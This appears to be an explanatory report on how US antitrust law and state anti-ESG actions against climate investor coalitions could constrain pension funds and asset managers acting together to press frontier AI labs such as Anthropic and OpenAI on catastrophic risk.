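# Antitrust and anti-ESG limits on investors acting together over AI risk

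## What is collective investor engagement, and which competition laws apply to it?

Collective engagement means two or more investors agreeing on a request and jointly pressing a company they own shares in to meet it, through letters, meetings, votes or public statements. Pension funds and asset managers (firms that invest other people's money) have long done this over executive pay and the choice of directors.

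In recent years, collective engagement has faced challenges under American competition law, usually called antitrust law, mainly over climate. Critics accused Climate Action 100+ (CA100+), an investor coalition that presses large greenhouse gas emitters to cut emissions and disclose climate risk, of organising something like a cartel among the companies its members held shares in. In Texas v. BlackRock, a group of states sued three of the largest asset managers on a related theory.

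The same dispute could arise over artificial intelligence. Some investors want the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (the "frontier labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties, large-scale destruction or loss of human control. Investor coalitions on AI already exist, but they focus mainly on ethics and human rights. A coalition on catastrophic risk might ask for more, including changes that would affect how fast the labs compete.

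### Why investors act together

Part of the reason is size. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, as Combs reported in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). At that value, a pension fund that invested $1.5 billion, a very large investment for most funds, would own 0.1% of the company.

Engagement is also a bad bargain for a small shareholder acting alone. Suppose a fund owns 0.1% of an AI lab and spends $500,000 a year on staff who can read the lab's safety reports and argue with its managers. If this work saves the lab from a $100 million loss, the fund's share of the saving is $100,000, so it loses $400,000 while the other shareholders benefit without paying. If twenty funds with the same stake split the bill, each pays $25,000 for the same $100,000 benefit.

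Large diversified funds have another motive, because an AI disaster would damage many of their other investments. Roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on the AI story, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The remaining reason is rivalry between the labs. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. They acknowledged that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma. Every lab might prefer all of them slowing down to none of them doing so, but each gains by continuing whatever the others do, so they all continue. A shareholder who persuades one lab to delay a risky model may therefore lose money without reducing the danger, because a rival releases one instead.

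An investor with shares in several labs could put the same request to all of them and so remove the penalty for going first. That is probably the best argument for collective engagement on AI, and it is also where the antitrust trouble starts. The labs are competitors, and competitors who all hold back together are the standard target of antitrust law. (Plenty of safety measures don't have this structure. A lab can admit outside testers or publish its safety plans without giving up much ground, and an investor can ask one lab for that without worrying about the rest.)

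### Who owns the labs

Before June 2026, ordinary funds had few ways to invest in a frontier AI lab except by buying shares in a much larger technology company, such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, or Meta, which builds its models in-house. Then SpaceX, which had recently merged with Elon Musk's lab xAI, raised $75 billion in a public offering (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion.

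OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but by December 1 it expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

A stock market listing changes which investors can engage with a company. Index funds, which hold the shares on a published list, had ten trading days to buy SpaceX whether or not their own investors wanted it, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). These funds cannot sell in protest, so they are left with talking to the company and voting.

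Voting will not get it far. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator before listing, sets out the arrangement:

- A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the directors.
- A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.
- The Class A shares that the public can buy carry one vote each.

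If every public shareholder voted for a safety proposal that the founders opposed, it would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in 2025, but a nonprofit still controls it (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). After that reorganisation the nonprofit held 26% and Microsoft 27%, and only the nonprofit appoints the board (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026). The money OpenAI has raised since will have diluted both stakes. At Alphabet and Meta, founders' special shares carry most of the votes.

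So investors in these companies have to rely on persuasion. This can still create an antitrust problem, because the legal test is whether the parties agreed, and a company can agree to a request that it was free to refuse.

### Financial and strategic investors

Pension funds, asset managers and venture funds are financial investors, which means they own shares to earn a return. Much of the money in the frontier labs comes from strategic investors, mostly cloud and chip companies that also supply the labs or compete with them.

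Before its public offering, Anthropic projected in a filing that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The final figures will differ somewhat, because Anthropic then sold more shares at a higher price. Alongside the public sale, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and a unit of the chipmaker TSMC paid about $26 billion for Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as the public's shares but generally no vote.

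Several of these companies have also invested in OpenAI. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Amazon's stake is roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI is also a major customer of Microsoft, accounting for $10 billion of its revenue, or about 11%, in the quarter to September 2026, as Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026).

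Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Their role as competitors matters for antitrust. A dozen pension funds asking Anthropic to delay a model don't sell rival models, but if Google joined them, it could win Anthropic's customers during the delay. Strategic investors can also put more pressure on Anthropic because they supply chips and computing power and run marketplaces through which it made about 44% of its sales in the first nine months of 2026. A coalition made up only of financial investors is easier to defend, though its members would still need to be careful about what they asked for.

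### Section 1: agreements that restrain trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, passed in 1890, forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little (a supplier that promises its stock to one buyer can't sell it to another), so the courts have long read the section to cover only unreasonable restraints.

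A plaintiff must first prove an agreement between separate parties. One investor acting alone, or one lab that decides alone to delay a model, falls outside Section 1. A clause in OpenAI's charter shows how hard it can be to tell a unilateral act from an agreement. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argued that a bare promise to stop competing might count as a unilateral act. But the rival would presumably have to consent to assistance, and once the two had worked out terms, a court might find an agreement to restrict output.

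Courts can infer an agreement from conduct, without a signed document, and conduct that is ordinary among institutional investors can support that inference. In August 2025, the judge in Texas v. BlackRock let most of the states' claims proceed, relying on allegations that the asset managers had joined climate initiatives, made parallel public commitments, met coal companies' executives and aligned their votes on disclosure, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025). The judge decided only that the allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue.

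The court must then decide whether the restraint was unreasonable, and courts mostly use one of two tests. Under the first, some agreements are per se illegal, which means the court condemns them without examining their actual effects or the reasons for them. Price-fixing between competitors is the usual example, and dividing up a market is another. The plaintiff only has to prove that the parties made the agreement, and a few emails may be enough.

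Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first define a market and show substantial harm in it, such as higher prices or fewer products. The defendants may then point to a benefit to competition. If they can, the plaintiff may still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. This process requires economists and years of litigation, and plaintiffs often fail at the first step. Much of the fighting in an antitrust case is therefore over which test applies.

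Felstead thinks a coordinated pause, in which labs stop developing a type of model once one of them detects a dangerous capability, might be the most useful AI safety measure available. He also thinks a court could readily see it as an output restriction, an agreement to limit how much of a product is made, developed or sold. Courts have treated such agreements as a textbook violation. Felstead was writing about labs that deal with each other directly. Investors are less directly involved, but Section 1 has no exception for people who arrange an agreement without selling the product themselves.

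### Section 7: holding the shares

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, is best known as the law on mergers. It forbids acquiring or using stock where the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. It applies to part of a company's stock as well as the whole, and a plaintiff does not have to prove an agreement, so a single investor could in principle violate it.

A holding can also be challenged long after it was bought. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and the government did not sue until 1949. The Supreme Court ruled against du Pont in 1957, holding that the government may act at any time when a stake threatens to lessen competition.

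Ordinary shareholders rely on the investment-only exemption. It covers stock bought solely for investment, as long as the holder does not use it, "by voting or otherwise", to substantially lessen competition or try to. The exemption does not require shareholders to stay silent. An investor who votes for better safety reporting has used its shares, but it is hard to see how that lessens competition. A fund that used its holdings in three labs to get all three to delay their next models would have a much weaker claim to the exemption.

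Strategic investors may struggle to meet even the first condition. Google owns a large part of a company that competes with Google DeepMind, and it would have to argue that it bought those shares solely for investment. Its lack of votes helps only partly, because the exemption also depends on influence by other means, such as those Google has as a cloud supplier.

### Who can sue, and for how much

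Four kinds of plaintiff can bring these claims, and a coalition that satisfies one of them has no protection against the rest.

| Plaintiff | What it can seek |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Court orders to end the conduct or sell the shares; triple damages for the federal government's own losses; criminal charges under Section 1, in practice mostly for plain cartels |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Orders to end the conduct or sell the shares; it has no criminal powers and reaches Section 1 conduct through its own statute |
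| State attorneys general | Court orders; triple damages for the state's own losses and for residents who overpaid; further claims under state antitrust law |
| Private parties | Court orders; triple damages and lawyers' fees for harm to their business or property |

Fund lawyers worry most about damages. Suppose five funds persuade two labs to accept the same limit on their products, and a court later finds that this was an illegal agreement which cost the labs' customers $10 million in higher prices. Federal antitrust law triples the sum to $30 million and adds the customers' legal fees. Each participant is liable for the whole amount, whatever its role, so the customers can sue all five funds or only the richest and collect everything from one. That could be a fund that owns 0.1% of one lab and co-signed a letter. The fund that pays cannot make the others contribute, because the Supreme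 Court ruled out such claims in Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials in 1981.

Settlements increase the pressure on the remaining defendants to settle. If four of the funds settle for $1 million each, the court subtracts their $4 million from the tripled damages of $30 million, and the fifth could owe the remaining $26 million. A defendant who expects to win may still pay $1 million to avoid that risk.

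$10 million is a small figure in this market. An overcharge of 1% on $10 billion of sales is $100 million, or $300 million once damages are tripled. In many AI cases, though, a plaintiff would struggle to prove the loss, because nobody knows what customers would have paid for a model that a lab never released.

Investors may avoid acting together because they are unsure whether the law allows it. Felstead argues that such doubt can deter AI labs from working together even on projects that would probably survive a lawsuit. There is also less official guidance since the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The trade-off looks worse for a pension fund than for a lab, because the fund takes on the same liability for a thousandth of the gain.

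Suppose a group of pension funds worried about AI risk writes two letters. The first asks Anthropic to publish the results of its safety tests. The second asks Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX each to stop training larger models, provided that the other three stop as well. The same worry motivates both letters, and it may be justified. The first request leaves the labs competing as hard as before, but if the labs accept the second, competitors will have agreed to develop less. Most of what a worried investor would want to ask for falls between these two requests, and the legal question throughout is when a shared demand for safety becomes an agreement to restrain trade.

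## How have US states, Congress and federal agencies acted against investor coalitions?

Since 2021, Republican officials in the United States have tried to drive financial firms out of climate coalitions, as part of a wider campaign against investors' use of environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. Most of this effort took place outside court. States stopped doing business with firms they disapproved of, attorneys general sent warning letters, and a House committee collected internal documents before any judge had ruled on whether the coalitions broke antitrust law.

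These actions range in legal force from letters, which compel nobody to act, to state laws, under which a firm can lose a contract. But investors considering a coalition on AI risk have to take all of them into account, because a firm can lose clients or spend years answering questions without losing a case.

### State blacklists

At least 21 states have passed laws since 2021 against firms that take ESG factors into account, according to Tjendro (2026). One of the most prominent is Texas's Senate Bill 13, passed in June 2021. It stops six state investment funds, including the teachers' pension fund, from investing in financial companies that "boycott" energy companies.

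The definition of a boycott is broad. According to the federal district court's opinion in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (W.D. Tex. 2026), it covers refusing to deal with a fossil fuel company or taking "any action that is intended to penalize" one. The firm must have no ordinary business purpose for doing so, and must be acting because the company works in fossil fuels and has not pledged to exceed legal environmental standards. The definition also covers doing the same to a company that does business with a fossil fuel company.

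The state comptroller, an elected official who manages Texas's finances, lists firms that boycott energy companies. The comptroller may ask a firm to confirm in writing that it isn't boycotting them. If the firm doesn't answer within 60 days, the law presumes that it is boycotting. The comptroller may also list a firm that denies it. State funds then give a listed firm 90 days' warning before selling their holdings in it, unless the sale would probably lose them money. Under a second provision, vendors with ten or more employees must promise not to boycott energy companies during public contracts worth more than $100,000.

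The first list, in August 2022, named 348 investment funds and ten companies, including BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, according to Axios' *BlackRock, UBS and 348 ESG funds "banned" in Texas* (2022). The Texas Permanent School Fund, which supports the state's public schools, later withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock, according to ESG Dive. That was less than 0.1% of the money BlackRock managed, but a smaller firm might not survive losing such a client.

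In June 2025 the comptroller, Glenn Hegar, took BlackRock off the list. The firm had by then left two major climate initiatives (The Texas Tribune, 2026). "We never set out to punish any of these firms," Hegar said in a statement, adding that he had always hoped they would take steps to get off the list (The Texas Tribune, 2025). He probably meant this as reassurance, but it also fairly describes how a blacklist puts pressure on a coalition's members.

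BlackRock has since repaired its relations with Texas's leaders. In May 2026 its chief executive, Larry Fink, appeared with Governor Greg Abbott to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians and other tradespeople (Bernd 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid*). Yet the state's attorney general, who is elected separately, continued to sue BlackRock over its past conduct, so leaving a coalition can satisfy one official without protecting the firm from another.

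In Texas, SB 13 and a similar law on firearms pushed out five large banks that used to sell bonds for cities and school districts. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (2022), by Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov, estimated that these borrowers would pay $303 million to $532 million in extra interest on the $32 billion they borrowed in the first eight months.

SB 13 doesn't apply to investors who press AI companies. But Texas had already used the same wording in a 2017 law on boycotts of Israel, and a legislature could easily adapt it again. A law that protected AI companies which decline to exceed legal safety standards would come close to targeting what a coalition on catastrophic risk would ask for. Even then, it would be hard to describe a coalition as boycotting anyone if it only asked questions, though easier if it threatened to sell its shares.

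### What courts have made of these laws

Opponents have won several challenges to anti-ESG rules, on quite different grounds.

Missouri's rules required brokers and investment advisers to get a customer's written consent before pursuing a "social objective or other nonfinancial objective". In August 2024 a federal court permanently blocked the rules (Lee, Gerber and colleagues, 2024). The court held that two federal statutes overrode them and that they violated the First Amendment by forcing firms to speak.

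Don Keenan, a retired public employee, sued over a 2022 Oklahoma anti-ESG law that made pension funds drop managers who boycotted energy companies. In *Keenan v. Russ*, the Oklahoma Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional as applied to the state employees' pension system. The state constitution requires the system to act solely for its members' benefit, and the law had added a competing objective, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Anti-ESG officials often make the same argument against asset managers, saying that whoever invests a pensioner's money may not use it for politics.

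The Texas case matters most for coalitions because it concerned the right to join one. The American Sustainable Business Council, a membership group, sued on behalf of two small investment firms, Etho Capital and Sphere. Texas had listed their funds, and neither firm knew how to get off the list. Etho had joined a climate strike in 2019, and Sphere had taken part in a "Virtual March to Retire Big Oil".

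In February 2026 Judge Alan Albright, whom President Trump had appointed, declared SB 13 unconstitutional and barred Texas from enforcing it. He gave two reasons:

- **The law covered too much protected speech.** An action "intended to penalize" fossil fuels could include talking about their risks, or joining an organisation of people who agree.
- **Nobody could tell what it prohibited.** The comptroller had listed firms that gave ordinary business reasons for their decisions, without explaining why he disbelieved them. He had also said in public that a firm could get off the list by leaving associations that promote sustainable investing.

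Texas appealed, and on May 29 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put Albright's order on hold. Its one-sentence order in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026) gives no reasons. Two judges appointed by Democratic presidents joined it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026). The hold lets Texas enforce the law during the appeal, but the court has not decided whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out.

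The third judge, James Ho, wrote separately to say that SB 13 "is about spending, not speech". In his view, a fund is free to criticise oil companies, but Texas doesn't have to give it money. He compared SB 13 to federal civil rights laws that forbid discrimination by institutions that take public funds, and cited another appeals court's decision upholding an Arkansas law on boycotts of Israel. No other judge on the panel joined his opinion.

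Ho's distinction fits some of the firms better than others. A bank that refuses to lend to oil companies is making a business decision, and a state can reasonably take its own business elsewhere. But leaving an association isn't a change in how a firm invests. If that was enough to get a firm off the list, Texas was at least partly judging firms by the associations they belonged to.

### Letters and demands for documents

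In August 2022, the same month as the first Texas list, 19 Republican attorneys general wrote to Fink at BlackRock. They argued that its climate commitments might breach its duties to state pension funds, and raised antitrust concerns about its work with other firms through CA100+ and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM). NZAM's members had committed to align the assets they manage with net zero emissions by 2050. BlackRock did not have to respond, but it replied the next month, defending its approach and saying that it made its own decisions.

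That October, 19 states went further and served civil investigative demands on six large American banks over their membership in a similar alliance for lenders. A civil investigative demand is much like a subpoena, but an attorney general can issue one before filing a lawsuit. The recipient must hand over documents or persuade a court that it shouldn't have to.

More letters followed in 2023. In March, 21 attorneys general warned more than 50 asset managers about their part in climate coalitions, shortly before that year's shareholder votes. In May, 23 attorneys general wrote to members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, and within two weeks AXA, Allianz, Swiss Re and others had left it. The alliance disbanded the following year. The letter doesn't explain all the departures, because Munich Re had already left in March, citing antitrust risk. But a letter from attorneys general is more worrying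 than one from a campaign group, even when its legal force is the same, because they can sue for triple damages.

### Congress and the "climate cartel"

In December 2022, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee wrote to the leaders of CA100+ to ask for documents. The coalition could refuse because Republicans were still in the minority. When Republicans took control of the House a month later, they gained the power to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands. They subpoenaed Ceres, a nonprofit that helps run CA100+, in June 2023, and BlackRock and State Street that December.

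The committee's staff published two reports in 2024. The first, *Climate Control*, drew on more than 270,000 documents and accused a "climate cartel" of activists and financial firms of colluding to force companies to cut emissions. The documents showed that CA100+ members divided up the companies they would approach and pressed the same requests. When a company resisted, they could escalate to shareholder resolutions and votes against directors. The second, *Sustainability Shakedown*, covered the oil company ExxonMobil, where an investment firm holding about 0.02% of the shares won three board seats in 2021 with support from much larger shareholders.

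Much of this was already public, since CA100+ published its requests and named the shareholder votes it considered important. The documents are good evidence that investors coordinated, but weaker evidence that the investors restrained competition, for instance by getting oil or coal companies to produce less.

In a 2024 reply, *Unsustainable and Unoriginal*, the committee's Democrats argued that Republicans had borrowed a bogus antitrust theory to protect the oil industry, and that investors were dealing with a financial risk in the ordinary way.

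A staff report has no legal force. No judge tested the allegations, and Congress passed no law against investor coalitions as a result. However, in July 2024 the committee wrote to more than 130 American members of CA100+, including pension funds, to ask about their involvement. The investigation also gave potential plaintiffs access to emails that they would normally have to sue to obtain.

The same could happen to an AI coalition's emails. A member might write "we need to get all four labs to slow down" out of honest concern about catastrophe, but a plaintiff's lawyer would quote it as evidence of a plan to restrict output.

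### Lawsuits and settlements

Tennessee sued BlackRock in December 2023 under its consumer protection law, claiming that the firm had misled customers about how far climate goals affected its investments. They settled in January 2025, and BlackRock promised to disclose more.

The states' antitrust suit over coal, Texas v. BlackRock, began in November 2024. Vanguard, one of the three defendants, settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million while denying any wrongdoing (Insurance Journal, *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million*, 2026). It also made promises about its future conduct, including giving its investors more say over voting (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Forces Wall Street Giant to Pay 29.5 Million*, 2026).

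Vanguard's $29.5 million multi-state settlement binds only the parties who signed it, and it doesn't establish that Vanguard broke the law or that another investor would. It therefore sets no legal standard for other investors, although Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, called it "a new standard for institutional investors", as quoted in ESG Today's *Vanguard Pays $29.5 Million to Settle Multi-State Anti-ESG Lawsuit*.

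### Proxy advisers and standard-setters

Officials have also acted against organisations that investors rely on, including proxy advisers, which recommend how shareholders should vote. Two advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the American market. Funds with thousands of holdings often follow their advice because they can't study every vote themselves. An adviser can therefore lead many investors to vote the same way even if they never speak to each other.

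In January 2023, 21 state attorneys general wrote to the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis, questioning their climate and diversity policies. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring proxy advisers to warn clients when a recommendation rests on non-financial grounds, but federal judge Alan Albright temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it against the two firms. Florida sued both firms in November 2025 under its consumer protection and antitrust laws.

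In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on proxy advisers. He directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to review its rules on proxy advisers, and the FTC to consider whether the advisers were breaking antitrust law. Because the order instructs only government agencies, the advisers have no new duties until an agency changes a rule or wins a case.

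Action against investor coalitions matters less for the AI labs than for most companies, because outside shareholders couldn't outvote the founders anyway. Action against standard-setters may matter more. In July 2025 Florida's attorney general subpoenaed CDP, which collects companies' environmental data, and the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks their plans for cutting emissions. An organisation that graded the labs' safety practices would do a similar job for an AI coalition, and an attorney general could subpoena it too.

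### The federal antitrust agencies

The Justice Department and the FTC have sided more with the states since 2025. In May 2025 they filed a statement in Texas v. BlackRock supporting much of the states' case, which the judge could consider but did not have to follow. The FTC has also pursued alleged boycotts by advertisers.

Some activists want the agencies to go further. In September 2025, the advocacy group Consumers' Research wrote to them about Section 7's investment-only exemption, suggesting that even a vote for annual emissions disclosures could cast doubt on whether an investor qualifies, according to Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock*. In their own, more moderate statement, the agencies accepted that investors can talk to directors about how a company oversees its risks and can seek changes in its public reporting. An AI coalition could make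 several useful requests within those limits.

### Consumer protection or punishment for a viewpoint?

Officials defend the campaign by arguing that the coalitions bypass democracy and raise prices. They say voters never chose the coalitions' climate targets, and the money behind them often belongs to savers who weren't asked. In a statement from the Texas Attorney General's Office, Paxton accused the three asset managers of using their shares to push "a destructive 'green energy' ideology" and of raising electricity costs by cutting the supply of coal.

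Critics say the officials are using state power to punish an opinion. Tjendro argues that the boycott laws suppress speech and association that the First Amendment protects. BlackRock has called the coal suit's theory "absurd" because it would mean that coal companies conspired with their own shareholders to produce less coal.

The critics have a stronger case against the blacklists than against the antitrust suits. Texas could list a firm without showing that it had harmed anybody, whereas an antitrust plaintiff has to prove harm to competition. If investors did raise the price of electricity by restricting the supply of coal, their views on climate wouldn't excuse them. The complaint about democracy has little to do with antitrust, because it is legal to influence a company without being elected, and shareholders do it routinely.

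Michigan's suit against the oil industry is a useful test because the political sides were reversed. In January 2026 the state's Democratic attorney general, Dana Nessel, sued BP, Chevron, Exxon, Shell and their trade association. She accused them of acting as a cartel to hold back electric vehicles and renewable energy, relying on the same two federal antitrust statutes as the Texas suit (McClallen 2026, *Federal court throws out Nessel antitrust suit against oil companies*).

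Judge Jane Beckering, a Biden appointee, dismissed the case in September. She held that antitrust law protected against only one of the injuries Michigan described, the higher energy prices that the state and its residents had paid. But she wrote that "the distance is too great" between the alleged conspiracy and those prices, according to *US judge dismisses Michigan climate lawsuit against oil companies* (Shepardson, 2026).

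The allegation in the Texas suit is that investors pressed coal companies, the companies mined less coal, and the price of coal rose. Michigan had to show a longer chain of events, in which rival technologies would have arrived sooner without the conspiracy, people would have switched to them, and energy would then have cost less.

Customers who sued over a delayed AI model would have trouble proving a loss, as Michigan did. The loss would be much easier to prove if investors persuaded several labs to restrict a model already on sale. But Beckering's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it would give defendants little protection against the Justice Department, which can ask a court to stop an illegal agreement without proving a loss of its own.

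### After the November 2026 elections

The campaign is about to lose some of its most important supporters. Paxton lost his race for the US Senate, and in January Nathan Johnson will become Texas's first Democratic attorney general in almost 30 years. Since the election, Paxton's office has dropped nearly two dozen contentious cases. Johnson called the cases "political stunts" in an interview republished by The Gilmer Mirror (*Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure*, 2026). *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that he plans to stop defending some Republican-backed laws and to review cases he considers politicised.

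SB 13 looks like a likely candidate for that treatment. If Texas dropped its appeal, Albright's ruling against the law would stand, unless the appeals court let another official, such as the comptroller, continue the appeal. The BlackRock suit is harder to predict. It is the biggest antitrust case against investors in the country, and Johnson, who says Paxton neglected antitrust enforcement, has made such enforcement one of his most urgent priorities. Even if Texas withdrew, the other states could continue. Alabama's attorney general said in March that they "still have work to do" against BlackRock and State Street.

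Democrats will also take control of the House in January, including the Judiciary Committee's subpoena power. Given their reply in 2024, they are unlikely to continue the "climate cartel" investigation. But the Justice Department and the FTC will remain under the Trump administration until January 2029.

These letters, subpoenas, laws and lawsuits were about climate and other established ESG causes, and none concerned AI safety. That could change if investors began to affect how fast AI labs build. Texas's Republican leaders became friendlier to BlackRock as it put money into data centres and the gas plants that power them, according to Bernd, and officials who want that investment might object to shareholders who slow it down. Democrats may be less hostile to ESG, but Michigan's Democratic attorney general has sued an industry, accusing it of holding back a technology.

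Friendlier officials in 2027 would offer only limited protection. Private parties can sue regardless of who is in office, and plaintiffs generally have four years to seek antitrust damages under federal law. A coalition that pressed the labs in 2027 could face a claim in 2031 from an attorney general who has not yet been elected.

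## Why did large asset managers leave Climate Action 100+ in 2024?

Three of the world's largest asset managers left Climate Action 100+ in February 2024, and a fourth, BlackRock, moved its membership to a smaller British subsidiary. No court had ruled against the coalition. The coalition had asked its members to do more eight months earlier, and a House committee had subpoenaed two of the four firms two months earlier. Either event could explain the exits, and a firm that left because of political pressure would have had good reasons not to say so.

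### How the coalition worked

Climate Action 100+ launched in December 2017 with 225 investors. By June 2023 it had more than 700, who together managed $68 trillion, according to its *Signatory Handbook* (2023). That total may count some money twice, because a pension fund and the manager it hires can both be members. The members approached 170 companies. The first 100 were the largest emitters among big listed companies, including emissions from their suppliers and from the use of their products. Members nominated most of the others.

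The coalition isn't a legal entity. Five investor networks run it, including Ceres and the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), which was founded with UN support. CA100+ members ask every company for the same three things: board oversight of climate risk, emissions cuts in line with the Paris Agreement, and better disclosure.

For each company, one or more lead investors set the year's objectives and arrange meetings with its managers. Contributing investors help with research and letters and join the meetings. Members can apply to work alone instead. Members must take part in at least one engagement a year, or CA100+ may remove them. This requirement doesn't apply to pension funds and other asset owners that join only as supporters.

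In 2023, a group of investors led by Generali and Kairos Partners asked Enel, an Italian electricity company, to explain how it would phase out coal and to give milestones for each plant. Enel then published a plan for its five remaining coal plants, including what might delay their closure, according to Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026). Enel had already promised to give up coal, so the investors obtained information rather than a new commitment.

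When talks fail, members may turn to shareholder votes. CA100+ "flags" some votes on its website once a lead investor has made a public statement about them, but it doesn't recommend how to vote.

The Climate Action 100+ handbook opens with two pages of legal warnings. Members are "independent fiduciaries" who make their own decisions about investing and voting. They must not share commercially sensitive information or jointly refuse to deal with a company. But the handbook also includes a request that lead investors meet contributing investors at least twice a year "to encourage alignment", and its first principle for working together is "No surprises". A plaintiff's lawyer would quote these passages to answer a defence based on the warnings.

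### What the second phase added

On 8 June 2023 CA100+ announced a second phase, to run until 2030. Climate Action 100+ (2023) set out the changes in a public summary:

- Members would ask companies to carry out plans for cutting emissions, as well as publish them.
- Lead investors would write a plan each year, including "escalation options" in case the company missed the objectives.
- Lead investors, and members engaging alone, would disclose how they had voted on flagged resolutions and why.
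- Every member would fill in a survey about how it wanted to take part. CA100+ might remove those who hadn't done so within 12 months.

Most of these requirements came with exceptions. Members had to disclose votes only where doing so was legal, practical and allowed by their own policies, and each member still chose its own tactics. Lead investors had to say what they might do if a company resisted, but did not have to do it.

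### The exits

JPMorgan and State Street confirmed their exits on 15 February 2024. BlackRock had transferred its membership a few weeks before, according to Fortune (2024), and PIMCO, which mainly manages bonds, left within days.

| Firm | What it did | Assets managed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | Moved its membership to BlackRock International | About $10 trillion in total | The second phase could raise legal problems, particularly in the US |
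| JPMorgan Asset Management | Did not renew its membership | $3.1 trillion | It had its own stewardship specialists and research team |
| State Street Global Advisors | Left | $3.7 trillion to $4.1 trillion, depending on the report | The coalition's approach was not consistent with its "independent approach" |
| PIMCO | Left | $1.9 trillion | It preferred its own approach |

State Street's words and the lower figure for its assets come from *Big firms with $7 tn exit climate investment pressure group* (2024), a news agency report. The higher figure and the figure for PIMCO come from Investment News NZ's *Climate action investment group loses US$9tn+ firepower as big guns withdraw* (2024).

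The announcements of 15 February removed nearly $14 trillion in assets from the coalition, according to Insurance Journal's *JPMorgan, State Street Quit Climate Group, BlackRock Steps Back* (2024). That was about a fifth of the coalition's total, and BlackRock accounted for roughly half of the amount removed. Vanguard and Fidelity Investments had never joined, according to ESG Dive, so CA100+ was left with little support among the largest American managers.

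Invesco left soon afterwards, and Goldman Sachs's asset management arm followed in August. In January 2026 Climate Action 100+ said it had more than 600 members, down from more than 700 in mid-2023.

### Which explanation fits best?

BlackRock and State Street both blamed the second phase of Climate Action 100+. BlackRock said the new terms would commit it to using clients' money to pursue emissions cuts, whatever the clients' own objectives were. That objection concerns a manager's duties to its clients rather than antitrust. State Street cited its independence, which is closer to an antitrust concern because a firm that makes its own decisions hasn't entered an agreement.

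The timing fits this explanation. Existing members had until about June 2024 to return the survey, so their lawyers would have had to decide early that year whether the members could accept the new terms.

In a statement on 26 February, Climate Action 100+ (2024) disputed that much had changed. It argued that it had been asking companies to cut emissions since it began, and that carrying out a plan was the natural next step after disclosing one. That seems right about what it asked of companies. But the second phase also meant more paperwork, and a written plan for escalating against a company is the kind of document a plaintiff or a congressional committee would ask for. A cautious lawyer could object to creating one even if nothing in it was illegal.

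Critics attributed the departures to political pressure. Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller and a Democrat, accused the firms of "caving into the demands of right-wing politicians" (NYC Comptroller (2024)). He had no special knowledge of what the firms had discussed, but the timing somewhat supports his accusation. The House committee had subpoenaed BlackRock and State Street in December 2023, after more than a year of letters from attorneys general.

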